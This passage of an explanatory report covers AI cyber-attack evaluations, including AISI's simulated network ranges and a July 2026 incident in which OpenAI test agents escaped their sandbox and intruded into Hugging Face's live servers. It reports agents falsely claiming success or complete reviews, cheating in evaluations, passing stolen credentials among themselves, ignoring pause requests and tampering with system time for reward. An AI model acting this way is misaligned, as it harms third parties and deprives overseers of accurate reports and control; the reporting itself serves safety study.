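An agent is even less likely to recover when the validator falsely reports success. To assess the validators, Lohrasbi and colleagues took verdicts from runs of the simpler scenario that used the expert's plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the explanation behind each verdict with the raw output and with evidence from a successful run, then rated it from 0 to 1.

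The explanations averaged 0.92 for caution when the validator reported a failure and 0.70 when it reported a success. Their scores for grounding in the evidence were 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. The validators apparently tended to overstate what the agents had achieved when the evidence was incomplete. These scores are one AI model's ratings of written explanations, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 30% of the reported successes were false.

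The panel of five also found, in 124 of 145 judgments, that the validator or the surrounding software had contributed to the problem. In some cases the validator accepted that a file existed, or that a program had started, as proof that the program worked.

Mamun and colleagues, however, manually checked every verdict in the runs with the expert's plan and found that they matched the intended criteria. Both findings can be true if some criteria were too easy to meet. For example, a validator that checks only for a new file applies its criterion correctly when it finds one, even if the program in the file doesn't run.

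Neither paper measures how often a reported success was real. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten agents on ordinary command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They reconstructed the first complete solution in each run, marked it with the task's official test and compared the result with the agent's own check. The solution was wrong in 93% of cases where the agent's check found an error, and right in only 52% of cases where it found none. The agents noticed 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they caught and fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions.

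Missed failures can greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a long chain. In the 32-step example, where each try succeeds 95% of the time, one independent retry per step raised the chance of finishing from 19% to 92%, assuming the agent notices every failure. If it notices only 61% of them, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, it never retries the rest. The chance of success per step then falls to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.95, or about 97.9%, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps falls to about 51%.

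A false success also makes the eventual failure harder to diagnose. The system's memory records the subtask as done, so when a later subtask that depends on it fails, the agent tries to fix the later one. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied outside hacking, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run and typically stayed hidden for another two-thirds of the run.

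An independent check might reduce false claims of success. Advani (2026) studied agents handling simulated customer-service requests in three areas in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In two areas, only the agent could act on the system, and agents falsely claimed success in 45% and 47% of their failures. In the third, the simulated customer could also check the result, and the figure was 3%. The areas differed in other ways, so Advani does not treat this as proof that the check caused the difference.

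Having a second model read the log may not be enough to catch false successes. None of the AI judges Advani tested was good at distinguishing them from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge would have picked out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them, which is another reason for caution about the validator ratings in the Canadian study. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models also judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation.

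### Late-2025 models on a network without defenders

The network in the Canadian study had ordinary security software, but nobody monitored it, and detection did not end a run. On a monitored network, each of Sonnet 4.5's 15 tries would have given defenders a chance to notice it. Mamun and colleagues note that the logs contain many actions that standard monitoring tools can record, but they did not test how many would have raised an alarm.

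The models are also well behind the frontier of December 2026, so the Canadian study's completion figures are out of date as a measure of what AI agents can do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, completed an average of 16 steps on a different simulated network with 32 steps, and the later Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. More recently, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded in all 12 runs on a harder network.

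False reports of success have been more persistent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including three from the Claude 5 family and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted within the models' limits. In 68% of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

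Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model in that test. In 39 of the other 53 runs, it claimed a complete review despite not opening every file, and at least one other model was more honest about such gaps.

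## The first simulated networks completed by AI

In the Canadian study, no agent finished the harder scenario even with an expert's plan. In April 2026 a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A month earlier AISI had published results for seven other models on its two cyber ranges, and none had completed either one.

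### A company network and an industrial control system

In the company network, called The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a route that includes reconnaissance, stolen login details, lateral movement and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack.

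Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. If the summary omits a password or another early finding, the agent may lose it.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says the attack has seven steps.

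AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so the failure doesn't show that it is weak with industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier report, covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, gave its result as 2 of 10.

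Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet models took longer to complete it. The number of steps in a chain is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

### What ten attempts can show

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its results on The Last Ones can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Completed runs |
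|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed can be misleading about a typical run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps. The other seven must have averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. The three complete runs account for about four-fifths of the gap between the models.

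A single success shows that a model can complete the whole chain, which average progress does not measure. Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 on average, but it finished once. McFadyen and colleagues, in their analysis of other tests, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, because one success could be luck. Kimi K3's result would not meet that standard.

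For misuse, however, a lucky success can be enough. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation applies to someone who has many similar targets and doesn't care which one they breach. It applies less well to a single target, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders or lead them to close the route. An attacker who gets only one chance needs a model that succeeds reliably. By July, according to CAISI, the most capable models were completing The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

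Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88% after six successes in ten runs, and under 1% to about 45% after one. If the two Mythos checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have got at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5's change from two successes to three is a difference of one run and could easily be chance. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on several simulated networks, also found unstable results across repeated runs.

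### What 100 million tokens buy

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. One run of 100 million tokens can therefore succeed where ten runs of 10 million cannot, although the total is the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

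Even a perfect run would need some of those tokens. In cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used by any successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task. A small token budget can therefore end a long attack before the agent finishes, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A larger token budget also allows more tries at a step where the agent is stuck. Suppose each try uses one million tokens and has a 10% chance of working, and the agent learns nothing from its failures. With 5 million tokens for that step, it gets past 41% of the time. With 50 million, it gets past more than 99% of the time. Its success rate would rise steeply with the budget, even though the agent never got better at the step.

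This makes the results of the 100-million-token runs hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones, with five runs each. Three of the models were still improving noticeably near the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low level, and the newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off at a high level, though it did not complete every run. In April and May, AISI had expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. That now looks less certain for the newest model in the comparison, although five runs are too few to settle it.

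Some evidence suggests that newer models do more than take extra tries. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, reports that larger token budgets rarely changed results in the past. Many older models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done, planned poorly and recovered badly from failures. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

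The researchers ran older and newer models with the same type of software, which suggests that the models themselves had improved. Better recovery from failed attempts would explain the change, but so would better knowledge of security, which would give a model more good ideas to try. AISI acknowledges that its progress graphs for The Last Ones can't show whether an agent stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

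Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tried to measure what agents gain from their own earlier work. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where every intermediate solution gets a score. They compared these runs with starting afresh many times and keeping the best solution. Early in a run, several agents improved faster than they would have with fresh attempts. By the end, across all the problems together, all four agents gained less from extra tokens than they would have from fresh attempts. On the programming contest problems that had human results, the strongest contestants kept improving for days.

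None of those problems involved hacking, and they differ from attack chains, where an agent that starts again loses every foothold it has gained. Continuing an attack may therefore be worthwhile even for an agent that learns little. But the study found that agents can keep producing better results late in a run without benefiting much from earlier attempts. Researchers would have to examine the logs for changes of strategy, as Lohrasbi and colleagues did, to tell whether the completed attacks involved better recovery.

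According to McFadyen and colleagues, the test software also reported whether an agent had completed the whole task, but not whether it was making progress. An agent that wrongly believed it had finished could therefore find out and carry on, but the software would not alert an agent that wrongly believed an intermediate step had succeeded.

Spending more can also be wasteful. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model cost $85 per run and finished three times in ten, each success would cost about $283. This figure tends to be high for very small budgets, because hardly any runs succeed, and to fall as the budget grows. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a mistake they can't recover from.

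### Estimates of how fast the models are improving

Two ranges are too few to measure a trend, so AISI uses a larger set of shorter tasks that each test particular skills, such as reverse engineering. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert and calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given probability. For example, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

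In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

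The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people had attempted those under timed conditions. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they were too easy to show its limit. The trend also depends on few models, although the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

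The token budget affects both the time horizon and its apparent growth. AISI kept the budget at 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones, but this limit holds back the newer models more. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million, the time horizon of frontier models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper, according to AISI. The 14-hour figure needs caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours according to AISI's description in May.

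Cheating is a further problem. In July, AISI reported that models cheated in all its evaluations of cyber capability. METR (2026), a research non-profit, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks at about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Other estimates of the trend are fairly close to AISI's. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, which tested hacking tasks with ten security professionals, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The studies use similar methods and so may share some errors, but they all find doubling times of months rather than years.

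### Networks with no one watching

The main objection to treating the completed ranges as evidence of danger is that the networks were too easy. They were small, the agent already had access, nobody was defending them, and triggering security alerts carried no penalty. CAISI adds that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. An agent that keeps trying may eventually find that path, whereas a real network may have no usable one.

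AISI largely accepts this objection. In its April report, it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It also said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for comparing the strongest models. It planned new ones with active monitoring and people or software responding to attacks as they happen.

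The reply is reasonable, but some parts of the objection are stronger than others. Starting with access leaves out a real obstacle, though models can sometimes overcome it. The attack chains in PentestEval ended roughly where The Last Ones begins, and even the older systems in that test sometimes reached that point.

The lack of defenders matters more, because persistence is much riskier on a monitored network. *AgentCyberRange* found that when a network had defences, agents set off honeypots (decoy systems meant to expose intruders) and left warning signs. Completing an attack and avoiding detection also seem to be fairly separate skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks that tested evasion.

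The objection that the networks were small and deliberately vulnerable is somewhat weaker than it was in the spring, because models have since solved harder tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, completed Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted way in but also no active defenders.

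## A hardened network with no planted way in

The Last Ones contains a route to the protected database that its designers planted. In Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, the designers tried to leave no way in. Two general-purpose OpenAI models still got in on every run they finished.

### How AISI built the range

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and worked with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber attacks, helped review the security design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network was also "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out in advance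 how someone might attack it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate parts for general company business, managing the systems and research. Each part has its own directory of accounts, so an attacker who controls one part should not automatically control the others. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

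The agent started on its own machine, connected to the network but without login details for the company's accounts. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part and obtain a particular administrator's credential there. This is easy to check, so an agent could not pass by wrongly reporting success.

SpecterOps had also designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. On 5 November 2026, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, which it presented as a way to bring OpenAI's security tools to its customers (SpecterOps, 2026). One of the range's builders therefore had a commercial tie to the company whose models AISI tested. The range took five months to build, so most of the work must have come before the announcement,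 and there is no sign that the tie affected the results.

### What a success means without a planted route

When designers plant a route, they choose the vulnerabilities and make sure the steps fit together. They can also count the steps, so a failed run still gets a score, such as 16 of 32.

Zero Energy has no such list of steps, and nobody knew beforehand whether it could be solved. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable way in. One model's success shows that there is a way in, which makes the failures of other models more informative.

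If the agent succeeds, it has found a route that the designers and reviewers overlooked or thought too difficult to use. This is much closer to what a real intruder faces, because network owners try to close the gaps they know about. The model also can't have memorised the solution, as it might have with the practice machines used by Lovelace and colleagues, because the network was new and its builders had no solution themselves.

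The designers planted no route into Zero Energy, but the network turned out to contain an important mistake.

### Every completed run succeeded

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even if that run is counted as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs.

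The agents succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate. If the attack took ten dependent steps, even a 74% success rate would require an agent to get through each step about 97% of the time, including steps it completed after a failure. Either almost nothing went wrong in these runs or the agents nearly always recovered. Recovery is far more likely, since people had worked for months to secure the network.

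GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to explain by its average skill. In Irregular's tests, it succeeded on 94% of individual tasks in simulated network attacks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If an attack took ten independent steps, a 94% success rate on each would give it a 54% chance of finishing, yet it never solved Zero Energy. That range probably either contained a few steps much harder than Irregular's tasks or required abilities that short tasks don't test, such as combining findings from different machines.

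The newer Astra model took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about two-fifths as much. The fastest of its twelve runs, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, so a budget of 70 million would have cut off at least half of the runs before they finished.

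These costs are low compared with the $2,500 to $50,000 that Peng and colleagues give for a thorough penetration test by people. The comparison favors the model, because a paid test covers more than one objective and ends with advice on what to fix. But for someone who only wants to get in, the cost of using the model would hardly be an obstacle. The length of each run would not limit such a person to one target at a time either, because runs can overlap. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and twelve runs of these lengths could not have fitted into four days one after another, so several must have run at the same time.

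Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now succeed every time, so the range can still show whether a stronger model is faster or cheaper, but not whether it is more likely to succeed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed The Last Ones. All three models tested on the range so far come from OpenAI, and AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

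### Hypotheses, experiments and home-made tools

AISI wrote in its technical report, which Zorz quotes, that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools and fixed ones that did not work. Some of this work required detailed knowledge of operating systems, cryptography and communication protocols.

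A fixed plan does not allow for such work. On a carefully secured network, the reference pipeline in PentestEval might rule out every vulnerability on its list at the filtering stage and have nothing left to attack, however good it was at writing exploits.

An agent that works by testing hypotheses can start without a known vulnerability. It guesses how a system behaves, then chooses an action whose result will show whether the guess is right. It uses that result to choose its next guess, and might eventually write an exploit based on what it learns.

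An agent that learns from its failed attempts can get much further on the same token budget. Suppose there are 16 equally likely explanations for why an approach doesn't work, and only one is correct. An agent that tests one at random each time, with no memory of what it has tried, needs 16 tries on average. If it remembers which explanations it has ruled out, it needs 8.5 on average. If it can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, it needs only four, though real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly.

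The behaviour AISI describes would also pass Lohrasbi and colleagues' test for meaningful adaptation. Building and repairing tools lets an agent recover from some of the failures that Deng and colleagues traced to missing or misused tools.

AISI says none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. Better models may explain the difference, but the ranges were different too. An agent has little reason to do original research when a planted route uses familiar weaknesses, so the absence of such research on those ranges is weak evidence that older models couldn't do it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy itself are better evidence that the models have changed.

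Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forming hypotheses. The Astra models may also have more security knowledge, write better code or track long tasks more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, any of which would help. To measure the effect of recovery alone, researchers would need to run the same model with and without the chance to revise its plan.

### The setup error

AISI had intended the agents to break into one of the company's outward-facing machines before they could attack anything behind it. But the range's router was misconfigured, which let them reach protected internal services directly, including the servers that control the company's accounts. This gave them much of the access that a foothold would have provided.

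This matters for any claim about breaking in from outside. If an agent could have gained the foothold in only half of its runs, a success rate near 100% would have fallen to about 50%. AISI's results can't show what the real figure would have been.

The error matters less for what happened afterwards, because the models still had to defeat the hardened services. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, presumably with the same error in place, so the extra access was not enough by itself. Real companies also make configuration errors, and intruders exploit them, but the result is still flawed as a test of the defences AISI meant to build, because this error let the agents bypass some of them.

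### Software on guard but nobody responding

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, which makes it more realistic than a range with no defences. But no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to signs of an attack. This lack of active defence is the most serious limit on what the result implies for well-defended organisations.

A median run of 15.4 hours would give a security team many chances to notice something, close a route or disconnect a machine, but far fewer if the staff go home at night. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening would typically be over before half past nine on Saturday morning. The test's lack of defenders is therefore fairly realistic for an organisation with nobody on duty at weekends.

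There is also little sign that the newer models are better at hiding. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, scored 52%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, scored 51%. This suggests that active defenders could still make a large difference, although only a test with such defenders would show how large.

### Safeguards and other departures from a real network

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. This hardly weakens the finding about capability, since the purpose was to learn what the models can do without safeguards. But the immediate danger also depends on who can get the models in that state and how often people can bypass the safeguards, and the test didn't measure either.

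Two technical compromises made the network less hardened. AISI turned off some built-in Windows protections, including one for login details, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The systems also had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Some vulnerabilities exploited in the test may therefore already have had fixes, so success on the range doesn't by itself prove that a model used a zero-day. Any such fixes would give less protection to organisations that are slow to install updates.

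These compromises may help explain why Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that this did not lead to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular used different targets, and a network with missing updates, some protections turned off and an accidental way past its outer machines would not count as fully hardened by a strict standard. The two results are therefore compatible, and Zero Energy should not be taken to represent every secure network.

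The range was also small, and all its systems were on the company's own premises. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. The range also had no real users and no old, neglected equipment. A real network could therefore be harder or easier to attack, because cloud security tools might stop the agents, but careless users and neglected machines often make an intruder's work easier.

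AISI also said the test might understate what the models can do, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. Nor did AISI measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Every completed run already succeeded, so any improvement would have to show up as faster attacks, lower costs or success on harder networks.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that an agent that can reach a network's internal services can defeat careful preventive defences when nobody responds to the attack. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability.

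### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the results. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

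The advice is conventional apart from the speed. It fits the real attacks the agency had seen, which were less exotic than what happened on the range. A week earlier, the agency had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. The NCSC argued that established security practices still work, but that organisations that neglect them now have less margin for error.

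Exposing fewer systems gives an intruder fewer places to gain a foothold. Zero Energy's setup error largely removed that step from the test, so the results don't discredit this precaution, and it remains sensible. Faster updates close known vulnerabilities before an agent can use them. The reason to install updates within hours instead of weeks is that a published fix also reveals where the flaw was, and an agent can start working on it at once.

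Neither measure does much against an intruder who is already inside and has found a vulnerability that nobody else knows about. The organisation then has to notice the intruder's experiments while they are happening and have someone available to respond.

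## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The agents in AISI's tests attacked only machines built for testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, and it ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later failed on Zero Energy, played a smaller part.

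### Warning signs from May to early July

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents and the agent had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to get online. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a message asking any other agent to supply it.

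By 26 May, agents had gained internet access, partly by using information from one another's messages. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using other agents' messages and gaining internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, so the run continued. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable.

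Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been exchanging messages, or why the messages mattered, although another team had seen signs of them in May. They repaired the service, but the same models went back to the same kind of task.

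### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 8 July, agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details and passed them to the others.

Early on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems, and that afternoon an agent ran its own commands there for the first time. Within 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

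By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. One agent changed a private repository, but the change never reached released software.

Despite this access, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the test, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

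According to the description of *SEC536*, a course from the security training organisation SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure in the clean-up because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

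| Day in July 2026 | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

The agents were busiest on the Saturday, when they averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

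The total number of actions does not show how often the agents failed. According to the security company Anzenna, 4,914 of the actions took place before the agents reached Hugging Face. Many of the rest were failed attempts, which gave defenders more chances to detect the intrusion but also more activity to review. Hugging Face had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, and the failed attempts helped hide the route that worked.

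### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company did not know who had run the system or which model it used, and had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

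The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

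Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its creator's control. Prosecutors might struggle to prove intent because no person chose the target.

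### A closed route and a new one

The repairs made in early July blocked the methods they were meant to stop. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But by just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way out. They tried and failed to regain administrator control of the service on 9 July, then regained it by a different route on 13 July.

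This is replanning, and the agents, at least as a group, would pass Lohrasbi and colleagues' test for meaningful adaptation. OpenAI had set up most of the runs to be independent, but agents in different runs exchanged discoveries and continued one another's work. On 11 July, for example, one agent confirmed that a method of running commands at Hugging Face would work but did not use it. An agent used the method soon afterwards, and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol later reproduced it on another server, where its attempts to reach more sensitive information failed.

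Sharing results can help more runs succeed even if no single agent becomes better at the task. Suppose that one of 16 possible routes works and that each of ten runs has time to try four. If the runs work alone, each has a 25% chance of finding the right route, so 2.5 succeed on average. If they take place one after another and each passes on its results, one of the first four will find the route and every later run can use it, so 8.5 succeed on average.

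Sharing was messier in practice, and one agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Some discoveries did not depend on sharing, since two agents independently gained the same control over their test machines on 9 July. OpenAI says that a single agent carried out the main chain of steps at Hugging Face. No experiment has compared these agents with equally capable ones that could not communicate, so the size of the benefit from communication is unknown.

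The models may also have retained knowledge from before the repairs through training. The research model had been in training while agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but not what the model had learned from being rewarded for such behaviour.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That model was in the same family as GPT-6 Astra but differed in the final stages of its training. A failed or finished run can therefore help later agents if they can find what it left behind.

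An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents made contact and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, so most took no part.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents.

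Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible, but agents clearly looked for help mostly when they were stuck.

Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the exchange of messages. OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use, to measure the most the models could do, and found that they rarely gave up.

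Training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent took control of parts of its computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

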